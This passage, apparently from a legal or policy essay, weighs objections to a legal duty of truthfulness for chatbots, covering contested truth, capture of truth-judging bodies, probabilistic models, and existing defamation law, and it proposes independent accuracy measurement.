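One objection is that truth is contested. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* notes that philosophers disagree about what truth is and whether objective truth exists. This is a good reason to keep a legal duty away from disputed history and politics, but it is no defence for a company whose chatbot invents a murder conviction. For questions in between, the duty could require a model to present the disagreement.

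The worry about who decides what is true is harder to answer. Evans and colleagues feared that political interests would capture any institution that judges truth, and China's use of "mainstream perception" as a standard shows how this could happen. Judges already decide what is true in defamation cases, but there a claimant chooses which statement to challenge and both sides bring evidence. Under a general duty, an official could choose which falsehoods to pursue. Democratic processes might reduce that danger, though a majority can also be wrong.

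OpenAI's defence in Italy raises the third objection, that a system based on probabilities can't guarantee true answers. A duty to take reasonable steps, like the one in the GDPR, avoids this problem because it doesn't require perfection. *Regulating Large Language Models* (2024), a report on a roundtable discussion, traces false answers to incorrect data, outdated data and hallucination. It suggests one such step, directing models towards trusted sources, much as ChatGPT's web search did in Holmen's case. But a duty to take steps can end up requiring little in practice, as the Chinese rules on "effective measures" suggest.

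Others doubt that a new duty is necessary. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that American defamation law can already deal with chatbots, without legislation or new rights. The rulings from Hamburg and Munich suggest that German law can too, when the falsehood has an identifiable victim. But careless speech usually has no identifiable victim, or harms thousands of people who each lose too little to sue.

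A more modest start would be to require providers to measure their models' accuracy. Lawmakers could extend the idea behind Article 15 to general-purpose models, but someone other than the provider would have to choose the questions and the metric. Otherwise, the declared figure could be as misleadingly high as Program A's 97%.
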